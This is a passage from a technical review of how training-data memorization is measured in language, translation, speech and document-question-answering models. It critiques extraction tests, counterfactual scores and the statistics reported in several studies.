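| 1 billion parameters | 1,032,872 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 12 billion parameters | 1,871,216 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

Recitation makes up most of the list at every model size, even though these models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed, a step that evidently leaves many repeated passages behind. But the number of recollected sequences grew about fourteenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while recitation grew about fourfold and reconstruction less than twofold. The largest model could complete almost 250,000 sequences with five or fewer copies. Extraction therefore finds mostly repeated text, but that doesn't show that personal details appearing on only one page are safe.

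The table's percentages for the largest model are calculated from the paper's counts, which do not match the percentages it prints (84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%). The error matters because Prashanth and colleagues describe a sudden increase in reconstruction near the end of training, and conjecture that the model had a breakthrough in generalizing more complex templates. By the counts, reconstruction fell slightly, from 3.01% of extractable sequences at 86% of training to 2.95% at the end.

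These shares also describe the makeup of the extractable sequences, not the chance that a sequence is extractable. If sequences with many copies are more likely to be extractable, repeated text will make up a larger share of the list than of the training data, but the list alone does not show how much larger. Prashanth and colleagues did estimate some rates separately for code and ordinary language, and found that the models memorized a greater proportion of code in all three categories.

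The extractive and counterfactual results contrast more directly on rare tokens. Among sequences that were neither heavily copied nor simple patterns, Prashanth and colleagues found that those without rare tokens were more likely to be extractable. Zhang and colleagues found the highest counterfactual memorization scores in text with capital letters and foreign languages, which tends to contain tokens uncommon in English. So the two procedures may tend to find different texts, even among those with few copies.

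A plausible reason for this is that a rare token starts with a low probability, so training has more room to increase it, which can raise a counterfactual score. But the model is also more likely to still get a rare token wrong after training, and a single wrong token makes an exact match fail. The evidence comes from different models and quite different amounts of repeated training, so the contrast needs to be tested on the same sequences.

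In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier question whether the three categories correspond to different processes inside the model. They examined attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given one. If recitation and recollection worked differently, a classifier should be able to distinguish them from these weights. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to do this for 54 ways of dividing the sequences, always with a separate class for sequences the model could not complete.

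The original categories did poorly. The worst class, recollection, had an F1 score of only 64.7%. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The classifiers labelled about two thirds of recollected sequences correctly and mistook about 18% for reconstruction and 9% for recitation.

Dentan and colleagues propose two classes instead. A "guess" is an extractable sequence that repeats or counts upward, or whose suffix overlaps heavily with its prefix. Every other extractable sequence is a "recall". With these classes, the worst F1 rose to 89.0%. Some of that gain comes from having one fewer class to confuse, but the difference is still large after the researchers adjust for random guessing, with about 53% for the old scheme and 84% for the new one.

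Most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the number of copies. A scheme that kept the old, narrow definition of reconstruction and grouped everything else together reached 87.7%, nearly matching the new scheme. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a heavily copied licence involves the same attention mechanism as a less common passage. They say that a significant proportion of extractable sequences are guesses, but they trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers from each class, so its results do not measure that proportion.

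Dentan and colleagues also suggest that memorization from only a few copies may be an illusion. The classifiers do not establish this, because a model can recall two sequences by the same mechanism even if it learned one from two copies and the other from a thousand. Dentan and colleagues also cite *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), which found that most supposed examples of such memorization had approximate duplicates or followed a template. That is a better argument, and a search for near-duplicates of the recollected sequences would show how many of them it applies to.

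"Guess" is much narrower than template text because the rule compares a sequence's suffix with its own prefix, not with other documents. A list of software components in which each line resembles the last would count as a guess. An options notice would probably fall under recall, together with poems and private addresses, because its later sentences don't repeat its opening. Neither set of categories separates template text from rare text.

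Prashanth and colleagues suggest that most recited and reconstructed sequences might not count as memorized under a counterfactual definition. If so, about 87% of the largest model's extractable sequences would have low counterfactual scores. They did not compute these scores, and some recollected sequences might also have low ones. The legal and religious passages among them often have close variants elsewhere in the training data, so a model trained without the passage could still learn most of its wording.

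## Finding extractively memorized examples in machine translation

The extractive test for language models does not carry over to translation, because the source sentence largely determines the output. Replicating a training target is therefore poor evidence of memorization. It is also common, as the large translation models that Dankers and Raunak trained for five language directions replicated between 13% and 25% of their training targets.

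Giving the model the first half of the target, as a language-model test would, makes this worse because the model then has the whole source and half the translation. The tester has to remove part of the source instead.

### How Algorithm 1 works

Raunak and Menezes cut words from the end of the source. They call their procedure Algorithm 1. For each training pair (a source sentence and its translation), it amounts to the following:

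1. Translate the full source by greedy decoding, and continue only if the output is exactly the training target.
2. Translate shorter openings of the source, and look for one from which the model still produces the whole target.
3. Divide the length of that opening by the length of the full source.
4. Count the pair as memorized if the result is 0.75 or less.

Length means the number of words separated by spaces, or the number of characters in languages such as Chinese and Thai.

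One example pairs the source "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with the German target "Warum in Peru studieren?", which means only "Why study in Peru?" The model produces the full target from the first four of the six source words, a ratio of about 0.67, so the pair counts as memorized.

But the target is a correct translation of those four words, and any competent model could produce it without having trained on the pair. The output for the full sentence is better evidence of memorization, because it leaves out the courses just as the training target does. The model also leaves them out when the source ends in "University Courses", "Short Courses" or "Summer Courses". Yet when the sentence begins "You study in Peru?" or "Advanced study in Peru?", the output ends in "Spanischkurse", so the model can translate the phrase but has learned to stop early after one particular opening.

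The Polish sentence about the Trinidad and Tobago football team has the opposite problem, because the shortened source doesn't name the sport but the model adds it anyway. Strictly, only a pair like this meets the definition of extractive memorization, because the first four words of the Peru sentence do determine its target. Algorithm 1 counts both. Raunak and Menezes do not report how many of their targets omit part of the source and how many add to the shortened source. Their other worked example, "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" with the target "Viktor Emanuel II.", is another omission.

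### The choice of threshold

A low threshold accepts only pairs where the model produces the target from a small part of the source. These are the clearest cases of memorization, but there are few of them. A high threshold finds more pairs, but the model is then given nearly the whole source, so an exact match may be ordinary translation.

Raunak and Menezes chose a threshold of 0.75 after early experiments on English–German. They scored the extracted pairs with COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation. The average score, where higher is better, was 0.02 at a threshold of 0.2, 33.7 at 0.4 and 53.98 at 0.6. So the pairs that the model completes from a fifth of the source are mostly terrible translations. This makes sense, since the model doesn't need to read the whole source to produce a target that has little to do with it.

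They report that a threshold of 0.75 gives very high precision in practice, but don't say how they measured it. They also used it unchanged for other languages, although they recommend adjusting it to the typical difference in sentence length between the two languages. Word order probably matters too. Turkish usually puts the verb last, so a Turkish source that has lost its final quarter has often lost its verb, and an exact match from it is stronger evidence of memorization than one from a shortened English source. The threshold is also rather coarse for short sentences, since a four-word source passes if the model produces an exact match without the last word.

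Raunak and Menezes did not run their algorithm on comparable pairs the model had never trained on, so it is unknown how often the algorithm flags sentences that are merely predictable. One flagged source is "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". A model trained on a reasonable number of European Parliament speeches could probably complete the German version from four words. In October 2022, Google Translate still gave the German for "ladies and gentlemen" when Raunak and Menezes changed the ending to "ladies and doctors". This error shows that a separate system had learned the same formula, but not that either system had memorized this particular pair.

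### Results for English–German

The main experiment used a model trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs, about 71% of them from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. Raunak and Menezes grouped the pairs by how often each occurred. They tested 100,000 random pairs that occurred once, 100,000 that occurred twice, and the 8,242 that occurred three to five times. Of these 208,242 pairs, 520 (0.25%) counted as memorized. The sample deliberately includes many repeated pairs, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for the full training set. Among pairs that occurred once, the rate was 0.17%.

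The paper describes the memorized pairs as lower in quality. For English–German, the difference is small. Memorized pairs had an average COMET-QE score of 51.57, against 54.79 for all pairs tested. The difference may be even smaller, since weighting the paper's group averages by group size gives about 52.6 for all pairs. Memorized pairs scored ten points lower than average among pairs that occurred once, but two points higher among pairs that occurred twice, which supplied 317 of the 520 memorized pairs. The evidence is much stronger in other translation directions, where memorized pairs scored 20.68 against 35.76 for Russian–English, 24.83 against 47.54 for Turkish–English, and 10.82 against 51.69 for English–Russian.

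Raunak and Menezes changed one word of a memorized source at a time to see whether the translation model would still give the memorized output. For each position, a second model that fills in blanks suggested five replacements that fit the context. The translation model still gave the memorized output 51.65% of the time when the changed word came after the point where the source had been cut off to test for memorization, and 16.65% of the time when it came before. When the first word was changed, the figure was 8%.

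Part of that contrast follows from how the algorithm selects pairs. It keeps only sources whose ending can be removed without changing the model's output, so unsurprisingly the model often ignores a changed ending too. Some replacements may also leave the correct translation unchanged, and there is no figure for ordinary sentences to compare with. Even so, users could encounter mistakes like leaving out the courses when translating a new sentence about summer courses, and one bad training pair may be enough to cause such a mistake.

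The sensitivity to the first word suggested a remedy. Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of each memorized source, translated it again and removed the exclamation mark from the output. "! Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" gives "! Viktor Emanuel II von Italien", with Italy restored. The method produced new translations for 339 of the 520 sources. These had an average COMET-QE score of 84.00, compared with 54.57 for the memorized ones. The exclamation mark worked best of the five symbols they tried. The procedure accepts any output that begins with the symbol and differs from the memorized one, so some of the 339 may be no better. Still, the high average shows that the model could usually translate these sentences properly and that memorization had been preventing it from doing so.

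Further training on the new translations, mixed with about 10,000 ordinary pairs, raised the score on the memorized sources from 54.57 to 68.94 without lowering quality on a standard test set.

### Are the memorized pairs template text?

Raunak and Menezes describe most of the memorized pairs as low-quality samples with "templatized source sentences and noisy translations". This description, based on reading the examples, is the main evidence that extraction finds template text in translation. The paper doesn't define a template, count the templated pairs, or compare the memorized pairs with a random set from the same collection. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether templates are more common among memorized pairs, because web pages are full of templates and a random sample of ParaCrawl might contain just as many.

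The Peru sentence looks like one of many near-duplicates, because the same site could easily have produced a similar heading for every country and type of course. But nobody has searched the training data for them.

The paper also reports type-token ratios, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The ratio was 38.72% for the memorized pairs and 7.64% for all pairs tested. A higher ratio normally means more varied wording, so the memorized pairs would be five times as varied, which is the opposite of what template text should show. Raunak and Menezes, however, treat a lower ratio as better and describe the memorized pairs as less diverse.

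Neither reading is reliable, because the ratio falls as the amount of text grows: common words repeat and new ones appear less often. The comparison sets 520 pairs against 208,242, so the smaller set would have a much higher ratio even if it had been picked at random. The paper's figures are consistent with this. Among all tested pairs, the ratio is 9.81% for the 100,000 that occurred once and 33.90% for the 976 that occurred five times.

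The Russian results support the template claim better than the English–German figures do, although the paper draws no conclusion from them. For Russian–English, the ratio was 18.09% for 1,384 memorized pairs and 19.06% for all 179,254 pairs. A random set of 1,384 pairs should have a far higher ratio than a collection 130 times its size, so the memorized pairs' wording must be unusually repetitive if they only match the collection. English–Russian gives a similar result, with 26.66% for 958 memorized pairs and 25.6% for the whole set. A proper test would compare the memorized set with many random sets that have the same number of pairs and similar sentence lengths.

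### The correlation with repetition

The other statistic that seems to link these pairs to repeated text is a correlation of 0.778 between the number of copies and the share of pairs memorized. It is calculated from just five points, one for each number of copies, and three of them are based on 17, 5 and 7 memorized pairs. Without the five-copy group, the correlation falls to 0.49.

The appendix gives the same counts for three more translation directions but no correlations. The last row of this table was recalculated from the published percentages, and only its English–German figure appears in the paper.

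| Copies in the training data | English–German | Russian–English | English–Russian | Turkish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 of 100,000 (0.17%) | 527 of 100,000 (0.53%) | 558 of 100,000 (0.56%) | 278 of 100,000 (0.27%) |
| 2 | 317 of 100,000 (0.32%) | 822 of 68,480 (1.20%) | 381 of 68,480 (0.56%) | 19 of 166 (11.44%) |
| 3 | 17 of 5,381 (0.32%) | 33 of 7,969 (0.41%) | 15 of 7,969 (0.19%) | 3 of 26 (11.53%) |
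| 4 | 5 of 1,885 (0.26%) | 1 of 2,094 (0.05%) | 1 of 2,094 (0.05%) | 4 of 15 (26.67%) |
| 5 | 7 of 976 (0.72%) | 1 of 711 (0.14%) | 3 of 711 (0.42%) | 1 of 13 (7.69%) |
| Correlation (recalculated) | 0.78 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.49 |

The correlation is negative in both directions between English and Russian. These figures are no more reliable than the positive ones, since they also come from five points, some based on a single memorized pair. But they do show that the English–German correlation isn't a general result.

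Comparing pairs that occurred once with pairs that occurred twice is more informative, because most of those groups are large. The memorization rate was higher for pairs with two copies in three of the four directions and no different in English–Russian. The increase for Turkish–English is very large, but only 166 pairs occurred twice. Beyond two copies, the Russian rates drop. If English–Russian pairs with three copies were memorized as often as those with one, about 44 would have been memorized, but 15 were.

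One possible reason that a third copy goes with less memorization is that pairs with different numbers of copies are different kinds of text. In the English–German data, the average COMET-QE score of all tested pairs is 42.91 for those that occur once and 73.19 for those that occur three times. Sentences that recur with the same translation tend to be well translated, and a good translation usually depends on the end of the source. Higher quality therefore tends to reduce memorization, while more copies tend to increase it. Separating these effects would require adding copies of randomly chosen pairs and retraining.

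### Distilled models memorize more than they should

Dankers and Raunak applied the same test to models trained by sequence-level distillation, a common way to make a translation system smaller and faster. A large model, the teacher, translates every source sentence in the training data. A smaller model, the student, then trains on the teacher's translations instead of the original targets. Dankers and Raunak also trained a baseline of the student's size on the original data.

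They tightened the test by excluding pairs with sources shorter than four words, pairs in the wrong language, pairs whose source and target are identical, and pairs in which one side is more than 1.3 times as long as the other. The length-ratio limit would exclude the Peru example, whose source is 1.5 times as long as its target in words and about 1.4 times in characters, as well as the Victor Emmanuel sentence. It should remove many pairs whose target leaves out part of the source, and the remaining pairs are closer to the strict definition of extractive memorization.

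The table gives the results against the original training targets, with the number of memorized pairs in brackets. The last column is calculated from the rates.

| Direction | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Student above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.875% (36,000) | 0.627% (22,000) | 0.356% (12,000) | 76% |
| German–English | 0.590% (27,000) | 0.446% (17,000) | 0.320% (12,000) | 39% |
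| Polish–English | 3.744% (55,000) | 1.433% (17,000) | 0.836% (9,000) | 71% |
| English–Polish | 4.736% (63,000) | 3.347% (35,000) | 2.394% (24,000) | 40% |
| French–German | 0.546% (10,000) | 0.407% (6,000) | 0.257% (4,000) | 58% |

These percentages are shares of the pairs that the model replicated from the full source, not of all training pairs, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.25% that Raunak and Menezes found. The teacher's 0.875% for English–German represents 36,000 pairs, or about 0.075% of all 48 million. This is lower than the earlier figure, probably in large part because of the filters.

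On average, the students' rates were 57% higher than the baselines'. Students also replicated slightly more pairs than baselines did, which would by itself lower their rate, so the denominator does not explain the difference. The result is odd because the students saw an original target in training only if the teacher had reproduced it, which was true of 18.4% of targets on average, while the baselines saw all of them.

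A possible explanation is that the teacher makes the data more repetitive. The word-replacement experiment suggests that the teacher would often give the same memorized output for several similar sources. The student would then train on several copies of a translation that occurred once in the original data. This would affect template text most, because sentences built from the same template are similar. Dankers and Raunak did not test this explanation.

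Students also memorized translations that existed only in the teacher's output, and these made up 59% of their extractively memorized examples. Given the English words "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student produced the German for "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic" and added the name of a website, which was in the full source but not in the part the student received. The teacher didn't add the name when given the same four words.

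The size of the increase depends on how the teacher is trained and how it decodes. In the main experiment, the teacher generated the student's training data with greedy decoding. When it used beam search instead, which keeps several candidate translations at each step, the student's memorization generally fell, and in one of the two translation directions tested it fell slightly below the baseline. Briefly training the teacher further on high-quality data lowered the students' rate by about 24% on average, but the results varied widely and the rate fell in only four of the five directions.

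Distillation has the opposite effect in ordinary language models, where it reduces memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a student and baseline with 1.4 billion each. They then gave each model 50 tokens from each of a million training texts and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. The teacher did so for 0.33% of the texts, the baseline for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. The result was the same whether the student learned from the teacher's probabilities or, as in the translation study, from text the teacher had generated. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, the student trained on probabilities reproduced 18, and the student trained on generated text reproduced about 50 in a separate run.

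Part of the difference may arise because the input constrains a translation more than it constrains a continuation. A translation teacher is given the full source, so it reproduces nearly a fifth of the original targets, and its student then trains on them. A language-model teacher continuing from 50 tokens rarely reproduces the original text, so little of it reaches the student. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also differ in training and in how they measure memorization.

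### Changing the source instead of cutting it

Altering the source is another way to deprive a translation model of the information it needs. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* with Bloomz, a multilingual language model whose training data included FLORES, a test set with the same sentences in about 200 languages. As a control, they used Llama 3.1 8B, which was reportedly not trained on FLORES. Bloomz scored suspiciously well when translating FLORES into several languages. On other datasets, its translations from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia had almost nothing in common with the references, so its skill at those languages cannot explain the high scores.

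Tan and colleagues then replaced the source sentences with paraphrases, or with versions that Llama had translated from another language. Bloomz still produced much of the memorized Tamil. For Vietnamese sources, the overlap with the reference was 62 BLEU for paraphrases and 79 for sentences translated from Portuguese, on a scale where 100 is an exact match. For a few languages, the overlap was still between 20 and 60 even though the new source shared almost no wording with the original.

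When the researchers replaced every name in the source, Bloomz's scores fell by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that names helped trigger the recall. But Llama's scores also fell by about 10 points, because the reference still contained the old names and a correct translation no longer matched it. A clearer sign of memorization would be an old name appearing in the output after the researchers had removed it from the source.

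This approach can expose memorized targets that Algorithm 1 would miss because the model needs something near the end of the sentence to produce them. But it would need an exact-match rule before its results could be compared with a list like the 520, because average BLEU scores do not show which individual pairs a model has memorized.

### Similar tests in other constrained tasks

The nearest published test for summarization is in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), which reports memorization rates of about 21% for a summarization model and 0% for a translation model. Zeng, Li and colleagues gave each model the opening of a training input and used a plagiarism detector to check whether its output resembled the rest of any training input. The inputs are news articles in summarization and source sentences in translation, so the test detects leaked articles and source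 sentences, not memorized summaries or translations. The 0% is therefore compatible with the 520 memorized pairs.

The detector also counts paraphrases, and word-for-word copies made up only 1.3% for that summarization model. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on another news collection, the rate was 22.33%, but it was already 13.98% before fine-tuning. No published study appears to cut off the end of an article and check whether the model still produces the exact training summary.

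Research on memorization in captioning models is even less developed. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) calls it an open question how to use a model's generated text to reveal what it has memorized about its training images. *Captured by Captions* (2025) measures memorization of image–caption pairs, but in CLIP models, which match images with captions rather than generate captions.

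Speech recognition has the closest equivalent to Algorithm 1. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), the researchers took audiobook sentences containing "mister" and a name, replaced the name with noise or silence, and checked whether the model still wrote the name. With silence, it wrote the correct name for 11.8% of the training recordings and 0.9% of the test recordings. It wrote some name from the training data, correct or not, for 55.2% of the training recordings and 49.1% of the test recordings. The model therefore fills the gap with a name almost as often in new sentences, but it produces the correct name much more often in sentences it was trained on.

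Part of the success came from the length of the gap, which was a clue to the missing name. When Amid and colleagues replaced each name with a fixed length of silence instead of silence as long as the name, the rate for training recordings fell to about 6%. A shortened source sentence can also contain clues to the answer. The training data may also have included the same character's name in other sentences from the same book, so the test doesn't show that the model learned each name from the recording in question.

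In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) extended the test to models first trained on audio without transcripts. They recovered the exact name from roughly 1% to 3% of training recordings and from none of the test recordings. Removing repeated phrases from the training data did little to prevent this, because most of the names were not in heavily repeated phrases. Extraction can evidently recover fairly rare details when the tester asks for one word in a known place.

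Another solution is to use input that is complete but too hard for a model to transcribe unless it has trained on it. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, point out that a correct transcript is little evidence of memorization, since a good model can also transcribe recordings it hasn't trained on. They added random seven-word sentences to the training data, spoken by a computer voice at four times the normal speed. Models that had not trained on these recordings got nearly every character wrong, so a correct transcript had to come from memory. The larger model transcribed sentences that appeared 16 times in its training data more accurately than almost any of 20,000 similar sentences it had not trained on.

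*When Helpful Context Leaks* (2026) finds that speech models can output sensitive terms both after fine-tuning and when someone supplies the terms as context. Only the fine-tuned case concerns training examples, so a leak does not always mean that the model memorized the term in its weights.

The most thorough test was done on models that answer questions about scanned documents. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) erased the answer from the image and asked the model the original training question. They checked about 5,400 examples by hand and removed those whose answer was still visible or easy to infer, which left 4,654. They then trained a second model without these examples and subtracted the answers it got right. For Donut, one of the models they tested, 63 answers remained after training on the sharpest images and 756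 after training on the blurriest. A model that can't read the answer has to memorize it to do well in training, and something similar may happen with translation pairs whose target doesn't follow from the source.

Some of the remaining answers were personal details that appeared only once or twice in about 40,000 training examples, so this extractive test did find rare text. When Pinto and colleagues erased all the text in the image instead of just the answer, they recovered far fewer answers. Most of the personal details they still recovered appeared more than six times.

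Finally, they calculated counterfactual scores from 25 IN models and 25 OUT models per example, measuring performance by whether a model recovered the erased answer. Answers that the second model had also guessed scored low, while most of the others were recovered almost entirely by IN models. The method isn't specific to documents, so applying it to the 520 translation pairs would show how many of them a model could complete without having trained on them.

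## Counterfactual scores in machine translation

The counterfactual method is easier to apply to translation than the extractive one, because the tester can give the model the whole source sentence. If the source determines the target, the OUT models will also predict the target, so subtracting their performance removes the part of the result that comes from ordinary translation.

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, measure performance by the probability that a model gives to the training target. For a source $x$ and a target $y$ of $L$ tokens, they calculate

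$$g_\theta(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\right)^{1/L}$$

for each trained model $\theta$. This is the geometric-mean probability of the target's tokens. The pair's score is the average of $g$ over the IN models minus its average over the OUT models. Without the exponent $1/L$, every extra token would make the target less probable, and scores for long and short sentences would not be comparable. Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study, adds that one wrong word can spoil a translation. The geometric mean reflects this, since it drops sharply if a single token is improbable.

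One pair in the study has the English source "We need a viable suspect" and the German target "Wir brauchen einen Verdächtigen", which leaves out "viable". Suppose, using invented numbers, that an OUT model gives the four German words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02, with the last so low because the model puts most of its probability after "einen" on an adjective. An IN model gives them 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The geometric means are 0.34 and 0.90, so the score is 0.56, nearly all of it due to the last word.

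Both sentences in this pair are ordinary, but their combination is unusual. A translation pair can therefore score high without rare text, as long as the target is hard to predict from its source. A strange source sentence can score low if its translation is obvious.

### Memorized pairs and hallucination

The earliest scores for translation pairs come from a study of hallucination, where a model's output has little or no connection to the source. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that small changes to a source were most likely to cause hallucination when the model had memorized the pair.

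The researchers trained ten models, each on about 101,000 of the 160,000 pairs in a German–English collection. They compared each model's own translation with the training target instead of using probabilities. For this comparison they used chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. The average pair had fewer than four OUT models, and the researchers dropped any pair with fewer than two.

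They then took the 100 highest-scoring pairs and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words in front of every source. They counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. The table gives the number of sources, out of 100 in each group, for which at least one inserted word caused a hallucination.

| Measure used for the score | High-scoring pairs | Random pairs |
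|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match with the target | 8 | 4 |

The first two differences are very large. With so many noisy scores, some pairs must have reached the top 100 by luck, but that would tend to shrink the difference. When Raunak and colleagues kept only pairs with at least four OUT models, none of the random sources produced a hallucination. The result in the last row is probably weaker because exact match is a cruder measure, and with so few models many pairs would have had the same score.

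The test compares the new translation with the old one, so if a model has memorized a wrong target and the extra word makes it translate properly, the test counts the correct translation as a hallucination. Raunak and Menezes later used an exclamation mark to cause this kind of recovery. Such recoveries probably explain few of the 51 cases, because most of the high-scoring targets the paper prints are reasonable translations.

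The other weakness is that the random pairs are not matched to the high-scoring ones. The top of the ranking includes "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" (0.94), and a line of arithmetic (0.65). An extra word might confuse any model translating such sentences, whether or not it had trained on them.

A German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" was mistakenly paired with "it looks like the technological problem is solved". This pair is at the other end of the ranking, with a score of only 0.08.

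Raunak and colleagues also tested repeated text, but did not compute scores for it. They added 21,000 false pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, in several patterns. In one pattern, 21 false pairs appeared 1,000 times each. The model learned to reproduce all 21 false targets exactly, and it translated ordinary test sentences as well as before. In another pattern, 21 targets appeared 1,000 times each, every time with a different unrelated source. The German–English model then output an exact copy of a training target for eight of 21 new sentences.

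The model memorized the 21 false pairs completely, but the counterfactual score for any single copy would be close to zero, as with the poem that had 100 copies.

### Five million pairs

Dankers and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale. They used one million English sentences from the public OPUS collection, each with a translation into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. They first removed many likely errors, such as pairs with very different lengths or with numbers in the translation that were missing from the English. For each language, they trained 40 models for 100 epochs on random halves of the million pairs, so a typical pair had 20 IN and 20 OUT models. The 200 models took about 1,200 hours of computation on a single graphics processor.

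Scores from the first 20 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20. Scores from all 40 have an estimated reliability of about 0.97, based on a standard formula for combining two halves of a test. That is enough to score individual pairs with some confidence, which was not possible with the ten models in the 2021 study.

The researchers plotted every pair on a map, with IN performance on the horizontal axis and OUT performance on the vertical axis. Models translate the pairs at the top right as expected whether or not they trained on them, and they never learn the pairs at the bottom left. Both groups have low scores. The few pairs with very high scores are at the bottom right.

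They also calculated 28 features of each pair and correlated them with the pair's position on the map. The table gives rank correlations for the features most directly related to rarity and repetition. Dankers supplied several of the figures for IN and OUT performance.

| Feature | IN performance | OUT performance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rarest word in the target | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.46 |
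| Splitting of source words into several tokens | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Splitting of target words into several tokens | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| Length of the source in tokens | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Number of times the target occurs | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.15 |

Word splitting is another sign of rarity, because a common word has a single token in a model's vocabulary, while a rare one is made up of several. By all three measures, pairs with rarer words have higher scores, because the OUT models do worse on targets with rare words. In the first row, models that trained on a pair predict its target about equally well whether or not it contains a rare word.

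Repeated targets have lower scores, as expected, but the relationship is weak. Repetition accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ranking ($0.15^2$), compared with 21% for the rarity of the target's rarest word ($0.46^2$).

This is a poor test of repetition, however, because all one million source sentences are different. A target repeats only if two English sentences have the same translation. Most targets probably occur just once, which would keep any correlation small. Near-duplicate pairs could still be common, but nobody has searched for them. The closest evidence comes from Dankers and colleagues, who counted three-word sequences and found more repeated ones among low-scoring pairs than among high-scoring pairs, particularly at the top right of the map. Template text would produce this pattern, but so would everyday phrases.

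### Why the noisiest pairs score low

The English sentences are the same for all five languages, so the study can compare scores when only the translation changes. Scores for the same English sentences correlate at 0.58 to 0.66 between pairs of languages. The score therefore depends on the source sentence, but also a good deal on its translation.

"She's not a child anymore" has a correct Spanish target, which models predict well with or without training on it, so its score is low. Its German target means "You spoiled the child, Matthew". German models predict this badly even after 100 passes over it, so its score is also low. "Kenneth, what are you doing here?" has an ordinary Spanish target, but its French target leaves out "Kenneth". Models can learn this omission by training on the pair but can't guess it otherwise, so the French pair scores high. The target for the sentence about studying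 in Peru similarly left out the Spanish courses.

The next table gives six English–Dutch pairs from the two versions of the study.

| English source | Dutch target | IN | OUT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is difficult to negotiate with people who CONFUSE AUSTRIA WITH AUSTRALIA. | Reworded, without the capitals | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change. | Leaves out the adventure | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
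| Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values. | Word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The last 2 years of my life has been one big lie. | Has "life" instead of "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| There are periods and stages in the collective life of humanity. | Adds "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| I don't know how she did it, but she did it. | Loose paraphrase | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

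A literal, correct translation scores 0.30 here, twice as much as a mistranslation, so a middling score does not mean that a pair is faulty. Dankers and colleagues labelled 250 such pairs by hand and found that paraphrases and inaccurate translations had nearly the same average position on the map. Targets that omitted something were easier to learn than targets that added something.

A noisy pair scores low if the models fail to learn it, as with the spoiled child, but it can have one of the highest scores if they do learn it. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a random million English–Dutch pairs without the error filters, many more pairs had scores close to 1, and many more had low OUT performance. The main correlations with rarity and length remained in the unfiltered data.

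Idioms are another case where memorization would help but often doesn't happen. A model can't work out from the individual words that a Dutch saying about bouncing a ball means "what goes around comes around". Dankers compared sentences containing idioms or proverbs with other sentences of the same length. Both IN and OUT models predicted the targets of the idiom and proverb sentences less well, and the counterfactual scores of these sentences did not stand out. Only noun compounds with a non-literal meaning scored higher than the comparison sentences, possibly because they tend to occur near rare words.

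### Scoring what the model writes

A probability-based score can count a target as learned even if the model would never generate it. Dankers and colleagues therefore repeated the English–Dutch analysis with greedy decoding and used BLEU to compare each output with the training target. IN and OUT performance correlated strongly between the two versions (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.80), but the correlation between the counterfactual scores was only 0.54.

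Noise explains little of this disagreement. BLEU-based scores are less stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of 20 models, but correcting for noise in both measures would raise their correlation with each other only from 0.54 to about 0.57. Subtracting OUT from IN performance is a more likely cause. The two rise and fall together across pairs, so subtraction removes most of what they share, and small disagreements between the measures make up a larger part of what is left.

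The broad correlations with features such as rarity mostly held when the measure changed, although they were generally weaker. Researchers can probably use either version to learn which kinds of pairs score high, but the two would produce quite different lists of the thousand highest-scoring pairs.

### Useful in training, but easily upset

Feldman's theory predicts that models benefit from memorizing rare examples. To test this for translation, Dankers and colleagues chose 55 points on the English–Dutch map. For each point, they removed the nearest pairs, up to 750,000 source tokens, and trained three models on the rest. They then measured translation quality, the probability the models assigned to the correct translations in a separate test set, and how often inserted words caused hallucinations.

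Removing high-scoring pairs generally did the most harm, and removing pairs with scores near zero did the least. The effects were small. In the thesis version, average BLEU varied by less than a point depending on the scores of the removed pairs. Dankers also trained models only on the pairs near each point. High-scoring pairs again tended to be the most useful, but results varied widely among pairs with the same score.

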